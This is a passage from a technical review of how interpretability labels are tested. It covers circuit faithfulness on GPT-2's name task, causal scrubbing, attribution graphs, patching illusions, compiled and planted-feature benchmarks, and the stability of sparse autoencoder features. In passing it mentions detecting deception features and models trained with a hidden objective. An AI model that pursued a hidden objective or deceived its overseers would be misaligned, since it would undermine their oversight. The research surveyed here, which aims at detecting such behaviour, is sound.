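Even the 87% depends on how the researchers disabled the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) cut individual connections instead of whole heads, which matches the proposed circuit more closely. The median score rose well above 100%, and other reasonable variations of the method gave scores below 0%. Scores also varied widely between individual sentences, so a good average partly reflects very high scores offsetting very low ones.

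Miller and colleagues conclude that how researchers disable components helps define the task. Replacing activations with averages preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Replacing them with zeros would remove that information, so a faithful circuit would also have to include the components that provide it.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on sentences where the proposed algorithm should fail. Some insert "Mary was happy" before the part about the drink, so both names occur twice and an algorithm that discards repeated names has nothing left to output. In others, "Mary" occurs three times.

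| Occurrences of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, which Nainani and colleagues traced to the test. In the original sentences only the giver's name was repeated, so the circuit includes only the connections that carry that name to the heads that detect repetition. Disabling everything else prevents those heads from detecting the repeated "Mary", which leaves "John" as the only name to suppress. In the intact model, by contrast, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two repeated names.

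When they searched for new circuits on the new sentences, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% overlap in the connections. The heads also largely kept their functions. So the labels for individual heads carried over better than the three-step algorithm meant to describe how the heads work together.

A label that explains a model's choices should also explain its mistakes, which is a harder test. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined sentences on which GPT-2 small wrongly ranks the giver's name above the correct one. When they disabled components the original way, the published circuit matched the model's choice on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Random guessing between the two candidate names would have matched about half of the errors.

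The researchers then restored 63 omitted combinations of head and position. On fresh sentences, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one sentence, the restored heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, which changed the output from "Sara" to "Courtney". This fits the label "name mover", since those heads still copied a name, but the original circuit lacked the parts that directed them to the wrong one. The model makes few such errors (225 in 26,000 test sentences), so they barely affect an average score.

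The circuit is now a poor test of automated labelling because it is so well known that a language model may label its heads correctly from training data alone. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the kinds of head and their locations this way, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

### Testing what every component is said to encode

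Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test the labels themselves. If a label is right, some differences between inputs should not matter to the component it describes, so a researcher can replace the component's activation with one from any input that the label treats as equivalent.

If a head passes on only the position of the repeated name, its activation on the sentence about Mary and John should be interchangeable with its activation on "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ring to", because the second name is repeated in both. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can receive activations from any sentence. The researcher makes all these replacements at once and checks how much of the model's performance remains. If the head were wrongly labelled as passing on the name itself, the replacements would come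 from sentences with the same repeated name in different positions, and performance should drop.

Even this test can't distinguish between labels that sort the inputs in the same way. In a sentence with two names, "the first name is repeated" and "the second name is not repeated" permit the same replacements. The test also favors vague hypotheses. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every component permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. A high score is good evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis permitted many replacements that could have failed.

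The method also takes a lot of computation. It treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large components that often do several jobs, so researchers have turned to circuits made of features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced such circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the study that includes the pregnant patient with high blood pressure. They trained a substitute for part of each layer, built from features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They presented the results as an attribution graph, with features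 as points and contributions as arrows.

Their simplest example is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers labelled features by looking at the text that activated them, and grouped similar features by hand. In the graph, features for Dallas activate a group labelled "Texas". That group and the features for capitals then activate features that promote the word "Austin". A weaker arrow runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

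The graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from the original, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". These swaps are stronger evidence than suppression. Many kinds of damage could make "Austin" less likely, but it is hard to see why the model would name the capital of the substituted state unless later layers used those features to determine the state.

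The swap confirms the group's label but not the label of each feature in it, because one feature may respond to Texan towns and another to Texan politics. Grouping features by hand can also make the graph look tidier than the computation is.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain how the model computes them. Anything the substitute model fails to reproduce appears in the graph as unlabelled error, and the graph omits features that matter because they are inactive. The approach is partly general because the features for every prompt come from one dictionary, but each graph covers a single prompt, so people have to interpret the computation again each time.

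### When an intervention creates the effect it measures

An intervention can also change a model's answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. The value of a is 1 when the first name in a sentence is repeated and −1 when the second is, but no later layer uses it. The value of b is 0 on every ordinary sentence, but changing it would change the answer. The researcher is looking for a number that both records which name is repeated and affects the answer, and neither a nor b does both.

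Now the researcher patches the direction a + b. In the original run, a = −1 and b = 0, so the sum is −1. In the other run, a = 1 and b = 0, so the sum is 1. The patch raises the sum to 1 but leaves a − b at −1, so a becomes 0 and b becomes 1. In an ordinary run, b never takes this value. The patch changes the answer, so it looks as if the direction a + b stores which name is repeated and passes this on to later layers.

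Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models, in the task with the two names and in factual recall. One way to detect them is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't reach later layers and patch again. If the effect disappears, it depended on the removed part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this check would also reject good explanations. A network that spreads information over many neurons will often store some of it in places that later layers don't use, so even an intuitively correct direction can count as an illusion by this definition. They blamed the illusions found in practice on how the searches were trained and evaluated.

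The reply weakens the check, but a successful patch still doesn't show that the label is correct. In the example with a and b, the patch works even though the label is wrong. Makelov and colleagues also described a direction in the two-names task that seemed genuine. Earlier work on the circuit had given them a good idea of where to look, so their confidence in that direction came partly from what researchers already knew about other components.

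### Changing one property and leaving the others alone

Geiger and colleagues tie a component's content to its whole causal role, which includes both what determines its value and what that value causes. Intervening on a component tests the effects of its value, but a change in the output doesn't show exactly what the component holds. Suppose the prompt asks which country Paris is in, and patching a component changes the answer from "France" to "Japan". The component may hold only the country, or all the model's information about the city.

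RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), tests for this difference. It uses things with several known properties, such as a city's country, continent, language and time zone. A researcher picks the part of the activation they think encodes one property and replaces it with the corresponding part from another city. The benchmark averages two scores: how often the targeted property changes to the other city's value, and how often the remaining properties stay the same. Replacing the entire activation does well on the first score and badly on the second. The best results came from distributed alignment search, the trained search for linear alignments, in a version that learned to change one property while preserving the rest.

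This is the intervention version of a precision test. It checks whether "country" is a better label than broader ones, but the result depends on which other properties the researcher tests. The properties are also not independent. If the intervention makes a model place Paris in Japan, it would be reasonable for the model to place Paris in Asia too, but the benchmark would count this as a failure to isolate the country.

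The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), compares methods on two problems: finding the connections that matter for a task, and finding where a model stores a particular variable of a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to label a dictionary of features once and use it for every task. But unlike the autoencoders, distributed alignment search was trained on examples of the variable it had to find.

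Some recent studies use "intervention" in a looser sense. Ji and colleagues generate images from a proposed label and describe this as an intervention on the neuron, but the images change the network's input rather than directly altering its internal activations. This tests what activates the neuron. They also disabled a few neurons. Neuron 39 in one image classifier responded to cats' eyes, and disabling it reduced accuracy mainly for cats and their relatives, so the neuron evidently matters for recognising these animals. Accuracy would have fallen in the same way if the right label were "cat's face", so the evidence for "eyes" comes from the images rather than the ablation.

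### How far a label carries over

Researchers usually find a circuit using one kind of sentence and describe it as the model's mechanism for the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether such circuits also work on other versions of the same task. They used four tasks, including the one with the two names, and three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wrote several versions of each task, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter. For each version, they automatically extracted a circuit, keeping the top 5% of the model's connections, and tested it on the other versions.

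Only 43 of 136 pairs of versions had circuits that each worked on the other version's sentences. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. Some losses were severe. In a task that lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains, one model's circuit for the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Other failures may be mild, since Rai and colleagues counted any loss larger than sampling noise as a failure.

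For GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of two-name variants worked in both directions. Nainani and colleagues found that the same heads reappear on new sentences. These findings can both be true, because the two studies used different variants and heads can keep their functions while the important connections between them change. A label such as "name mover" may therefore be safe to reuse even when a diagram of the whole circuit is not.

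A faithful circuit may combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and extracted one circuit from the mixture. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, so the two tasks hardly share a mechanism. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections were also in at least one of the two single-task circuits. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's high scores could have given one label to two largely separate computations.

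The test that Geiger and colleagues value most is predicting behaviour on new kinds of input. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), using tasks for which interventions had already located the variables of an algorithm inside the model. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two limits, and the variables record whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers tried to predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly.

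Two methods predict whether a model will answer correctly by examining a variable in the algorithm it is thought to use. The first swaps the variable's value during the run and checks whether the output changes as it would if the model were using the algorithm. If it does, the model is probably using the algorithm on this input and will probably be right. The second reads the variable's value and bases the prediction on that. Both worked well on familiar inputs. On new kinds of input, they did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role, such as the model's confidence in its answer.

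This is better evidence for a label than another successful swap on familiar sentences, since false alignments can pass those swaps too. Interventions can also help in placing probes, because a probe is more reliable where the model uses a variable than where the variable is merely readable. But each prediction concerns one task, for which somebody had already proposed an algorithm and found its variables. The method can indicate that the model has stopped using that algorithm on a new input, but it can't identify what the model is doing instead, and the next task needs a new algorithm and search.

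## Testing methods on networks whose contents are known

Researchers have revised the circuit for Mary and John several times, but nobody can say how close the latest version is to what GPT-2 small really does, because the correct circuit is unknown. Tests on a trained network compare one method's findings with another's, or with the network's behaviour, which many explanations may fit. To measure how reliable a method is, researchers need networks for which they fixed the right answer beforehand. They can then apply the method without using that answer and count how often it is right.

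Researchers can compute a network's weights directly from a program, train a network until it contains a chosen circuit, or generate artificial activations from chosen features without a network. They can also test a method on networks with random weights. These networks have learned no concepts, so if the method seems to find learned concepts in them, the result is a false alarm.

### Compiling a program into weights

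*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Tracr translates operations that change the value at each position separately into feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process one token at a time. It translates operations that move information between positions into attention heads.

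One example program calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it first computes a variable, is_x, with values 1, 0, 0 and 1. It then averages these values up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network's activations have 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. One feed-forward block computes is_x and one attention head does the averaging. The network also has an attention layer and a feed-forward block that do nothing, because the two kinds of layer must alternate. A method is wrong if it assigns a role to these idle parts or attributes the computation of is_x to the attention head.

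Lindner and colleagues proposed such networks as tests for probes, causal tracing and other methods. How each network works is known exactly, because it comes from the construction rather than from an experiment. But the networks are unrealistically tidy. Every variable has its own dimensions and most weights are zero, so a method could do well by looking for isolated neurons and then fail on a language model that spreads each concept over many neurons.

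To make the networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in overlapping directions, as researchers believe language models do. But the projection leaves the rest of the structure unchanged, so components whose weights are all zero stay that way.

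### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained an ordinary-looking network to implement a given algorithm. Before training, they chose which attention heads and feed-forward blocks would hold each of the algorithm's variables. During training, they made the same interchange interventions on the network and the algorithm and penalised the network whenever its answer differed from the algorithm's.

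A network can pass these swaps even if the intended circuit is only part of the one it actually uses. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2 and the network has three components, only one of which belongs to the intended circuit. That component can pass every swap while the other two still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained the network until it passed every swap of both kinds on a separate set of inputs.

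The collection has 86 networks. Most implement programs that Tracr can compile, and one implements a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit, with three steps instead of seven kinds of attention head. To check how realistic the networks were, Gupta and colleagues ran a circuit-finding method on them, on Tracr's networks and on normally trained ones, then disabled the components the method rejected. The effect on accuracy in the normally trained networks was closer to the effect in the collection's networks than to the effect in Tracr's.

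They then tested five automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks, scoring each method by how well it ranked the circuit's connections above all others. ACDC, which intervenes on the network to see which connections matter, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison had found the two methods about equally good, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be incomplete.

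Edge attribution patching requires less computation. It estimates a connection's importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. The basic version did poorly, but a version that combines gradients from several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. On one network, every method except basic edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

The training procedure may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every swap. Small gradients would put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have on a normal network.

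The answer key is also less certain than Tracr's, because it rests on intervention tests. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit did affect the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it puts the network in a state it never normally enters. However, Gupta and colleagues assigned variables to whole components before training, so the match cannot be an artifact of a flexible map fitted afterwards, which is a risk when searching for alignments.

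### Planting features in artificial activations

InterpBench's networks each do one small task and have too few features to test a sparse autoencoder. For that, researchers generate activations directly. They choose a large set of directions as the true features, pick a few to be active in each sample, and add them up. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used the formula

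x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. They planted 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 units and a target of 20 active at a time. A real language model doesn't come with this information, so the test was generous in that respect.

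When all the features were equally common, TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of units active for every sample, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, and one of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200. A feature counted as found if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet the other three designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good.

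Features in language models differ greatly in how often they are active, so Korznikov and colleagues also tried a version with common and rare features. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7% to 9%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

An autoencoder can reproduce activations without finding the true features, because other sets of directions may also reproduce them. Suppose one feature points north and another east, and the two are often active together. One unit pointing north-east can reproduce their sum, which would otherwise take two active units. Training rewards accurate reproduction with few active units, so it can favour the wrong set of directions.

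In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features with more realistic relationships. Some features are active together more often than by chance. Others form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoders only 4,096 units because they assume that a language model also has more features than any autoencoder trained on it has units.

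They treated each unit as a detector for the planted feature it most resembled and calculated its F1, the score that combines precision and recall. The best autoencoder design averaged about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the correct answers for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information in an easily readable form, and the autoencoders failed to separate it fully. Every planted feature was a linear direction, so this failure can't be blamed on features that aren't, as a sparse autoencoder's failures often are.

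Another design, matching pursuit, chooses its active units one at a time. It reproduced the activations best but matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, it reproduced the activations better but matched the planted features worse. With stronger correlations between features, the autoencoders also reproduced more of the variation but detected the features slightly less well.

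Other tests had better results. Heap and colleagues recovered planted features almost perfectly when they gave the autoencoder enough units and chose the right penalty for activity. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a new training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 features. The tests differed greatly in difficulty:

| Test | Planted features | Dimensions | Average number active | Result |
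|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 5 | Nearly perfect recovery with the right settings |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 4,096 | 128 | 3 | Nearly all recovered |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | F1 of about 0.88 for the best design's units |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equally common features | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 99.9% for TopK, almost none for three others |
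| Korznikov and colleagues, common and rare features | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 43% for TopK, 7–9% for three others |

Heap and colleagues used about two active features per 100 dimensions in their tests, as did *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, while Korznikov and colleagues used 20. This difference fits the conclusion of *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that full recovery generally fails unless very few features are active at once. But sparsity can't be the whole explanation, since TopK recovered almost everything in one of the harder tests.

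### Do the usual scores notice a bad dictionary?

Researchers can also use planted features to test the scores they use to judge autoencoders on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes training autoencoders on artificial activations, calculating a standard score for each, and checking whether the score rises and falls with how well the autoencoder matches the planted features. This check works for sparse probing, for example, which measures how well a few units can predict a chosen property.

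The planted features can't be used to test automatic labels, because they are random directions with no meaning in words, so there is no correct label to compare with. Gupta and colleagues point to another benchmark, FIND, that does test descriptions in words. The tool chooses inputs for a function, receives the outputs, and has to describe what the function does. This tests whether the tool can describe a known function, but not whether an autoencoder has found the right features.

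Korznikov and colleagues ran a control experiment on real models to test label scores. They trained autoencoders on activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but prevented part of each autoencoder from learning. In one version, each unit's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A language model wrote labels for 200 units and used them to predict which passages would activate each unit. The average accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.50 for guessing.

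That limit still leaves room for learning. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point. The rest of the autoencoder, which determines when each unit is active, also trained normally. A label describes when a unit is active, so a high label score is less surprising than the phrase "near-random directions" suggests.

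Stricter controls did worse on several measures. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions fixed at random values, the autoencoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, which tests whether one property of a city can be changed while the others are preserved, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. When they instead fixed at random which inputs each unit responds to, only about 30% of the units had label scores above 0.7. In sparse probing, the best single unit with fixed random directions predicted properties such as sentiment with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as after full training. Among tens of thousands of units, some will match almost any property by chance.

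Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. If a new design clearly beat these controls, that would be better evidence that it had learned real features.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Making the network itself random is a more complete control. Flexible alignment maps had already failed this control, because they matched random networks to algorithms. Heap and colleagues applied it to label scores by comparing trained Pythia models with random copies. They made the copies in several ways so that the result wouldn't depend on one kind of randomness. Some copies had Pythia's weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and in one version they kept the trained embeddings.

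The autoencoders for all these networks had 64 units per dimension of the activations, with 32 active at a time. In the largest model, labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained network. Training the autoencoders for two smaller models on ten times as much text did not change the overall pattern. For a model with a billion parameters, autoencoders with very few units reproduced the activations much less accurately, but their labels scored about the same.

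A random network can produce such features because it preserves structure from its input. If an activation x is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx, a sum of the same features pointing in new directions. An autoencoder can find these as easily as the originals. In text, the same token always starts with the same embedding, even if that embedding is random, so the token can remain identifiable through many layers. The control that gave each occurrence of a token fresh noise removed this regularity, which explains its poor label scores.

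Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can add sparse structure. After they passed artificial data or word embeddings through a small random network, an autoencoder could reproduce the result with less activity. They don't say which of the two effects matters more in the Pythia copies.

Replies to the study mostly accepted the result but disputed what it implied about sparse autoencoders. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributes the similar scores to the many features that respond to only one token, since these are the easiest to label. The commenter also quotes Anthropic's 2023 check of a one-layer model with random weights. Many of that model's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

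Heap and colleagues reported measurements that support this reply. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, but in random copies it didn't. In the largest trained model, some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. In the random copies, labels tended to become less accurate as the spread increased. The average score didn't show this difference. The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its later version makes the narrower claim that average label scores don't prove that a model has learned anything interesting.

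The random copies also contain a few features whose correct label is easy to see. The strongest examples for one feature all contain "Stark", in the place name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the fictional character Tony Stark. The language model labeled this feature "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". That label describes a shared meaning, but the examples share only a string of letters. A person would probably catch this error at once, but only because the correct label is so simple.

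### From a method's record to one label

Good results on built networks are weak evidence about large language models. The InterpBench network for the Mary and John task has six layers with four attention heads each and performs only that task, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks. The planted-feature tests assume that every feature is a straight direction, which is not true of the days of the week in some language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody can set the artificial data to match. Language models trained to have a hidden objective are more realistic, but researchers know only one fact about their contents.

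Poor results are harder to dismiss. If a sparse autoencoder can't recover features that fit its assumptions exactly, it is unlikely to do better when they fit only roughly. There are exceptions, such as on InterpBench, where small gradients may have handicapped some methods. A failure is most convincing when it persists across different versions of the test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, hierarchy and frequency of the features, and the ranking of the autoencoder designs stayed largely the same.

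Even a perfect benchmark would measure only how often a method is right, not whether it is right about a particular feature. But researchers need such rates to interpret any test of a single label. Suppose a test passes 90% of correct labels. If it also passes 85% of wrong ones, passing barely changes the odds that a label is correct, multiplying them by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If it passes only 10% of wrong ones, passing multiplies the odds by 9. Measuring these rates requires many labels that researchers already know to be right or wrong, so they can't be learned by studying one label more closely.

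Validating labels case by case therefore requires general evidence about the tests used, but not a translation scheme. ACDC finds one circuit at a time, but researchers can still measure how often it succeeds on a benchmark. They then have to judge whether a new case resembles those in the benchmark. In Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic test, TopK's 43% came mostly from common features, and its success rate on rare ones was much lower. A feature for deception may well be active on very little of a model's text, in which case the average success rate would overstate how reliable its label is.

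## Whether feature dictionaries agree across training runs and sizes

Researchers can't repeat the planted-feature tests on a real language model because nobody has a list of its correct features. But they can train a second sparse autoencoder on the same activations and check whether it learns the same dictionary. If two dictionaries reproduce the activations equally well but divide them into different features, a label that passed every test in one may have no counterpart in the other. It would then be unclear whether the label describes the language model or only one way of dividing up its activations.

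### Why the training objective allows several answers

Let f be the list of feature strengths that a sparse autoencoder assigns to an activation x, and x̂ the activation it rebuilds from them. Training minimises

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) measures how active the features are, often as the sum of their strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. TopK has no such penalty because it fixes the number of active features at k.

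The order of the features in a dictionary doesn't matter. But the features themselves can also differ, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show with an example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, so it uses only "blue square". Both reproduce the activations perfectly. The larger one does so with fewer active features, but it has no feature for "blue".

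Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. The objective has many local minima (solutions that no small change would improve), and the random starting weights determine which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give this as the mathematical reason for the disagreements they found.

Under some conditions, only one dictionary fits. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem about activations built from at most k features each. If different combinations of k features never give the same activation and the data cover enough combinations, two dictionaries that both reproduce the activations perfectly must be the same, apart from order and scale. Real autoencoders don't reproduce activations perfectly, and for 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, the number of samples the theorem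 assumes has more than 300 digits. Dictionaries might still agree with each other when trained on far less data, but researchers have to test that by experiment.

### Training again with another random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to maximize the overall similarity of the paired directions, once with the directions the encoder uses to detect features and once with those the decoder uses to rebuild activations. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

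By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the share was 30%. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

Features without a match had lower label scores on average, but some scored well. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder would probably not have known that the activations contained this information about legal citations.

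Song and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that careful design and training can make dictionaries highly consistent. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. This is the average similarity of all feature pairs after the best one-to-one matching, based only on decoder directions, rather than the share of features that match. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other 40% had 0.40, the average would be 0.73, but at most 60% would pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold.

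They also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, used half as many features, and took activations from a different place in the model. So the gap comes partly from the measure and partly from real differences in the dictionaries. About 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which suggests much better agreement than in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, even without the averaging.

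Song and colleagues then had a language model label both features in a sample of pairs and rate from 1 to 10 how similar the labels' meanings were. Pairs with the most similar features averaged 8.28, and those with the least similar averaged 1.71, so a feature that reappears usually gets a similar label. But the rarest features, those active on fewer than about three tokens in a million, had an average feature similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common. Rare behaviours such as deception are therefore again harder to capture consistently.

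The two papers also disagree about design. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard design with an activity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) agree with Paulo and Belrose in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that about 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. With the standard design and similar sparsity, 81% reappeared almost every time and 0.3% almost never, but that design reproduced less of the variation in the activations (83% compared with 89%).

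The number of features allowed to be active can matter even more, as Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found with Pythia-70M:

| Study | Language model | Features in the dictionary | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, similarity of at least 0.7 | 30% |
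| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | The same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder similarity of matched pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, 64 active | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder match of at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, 128 active | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | The same | 56% |
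| Lim and colleagues, 256 active | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | The same | 3% |

In the last row, most features never became active, and even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. All of these studies except possibly Song and colleagues' kept the data in a fixed order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes dictionaries easier to match, so agreement could be lower if the order changed too.

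### What the unstable features are

The features that do not reappear matter less to the language model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of stable and unstable features from the reconstructed activations, taking four times as many unstable ones because these are active less often. Removing the stable features still harmed the predictions much more. Labels for unstable features also tended to describe surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features.

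Unstable features don't seem to be just noise, however, because as a group they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run. That part has fewer dimensions than the part the stable features occupy. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 planted features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time. They also found the same plane in different runs, but the directions they learned within it varied, and each had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability in language models arises this way. Where it does, a label for the whole plane could be reproducible even though labels for single features in it are not.

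Retraining can also reveal problems that don't show up in label scores. Heap and colleagues had shown that features of random networks can get good labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the labels could again score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately even when its features are unstable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens were enough for reconstruction close to the reference, but only 2% of features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. More training did not remove all the instability in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, where the unstable share levelled off at about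 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### A feature with exceptions that another feature explains

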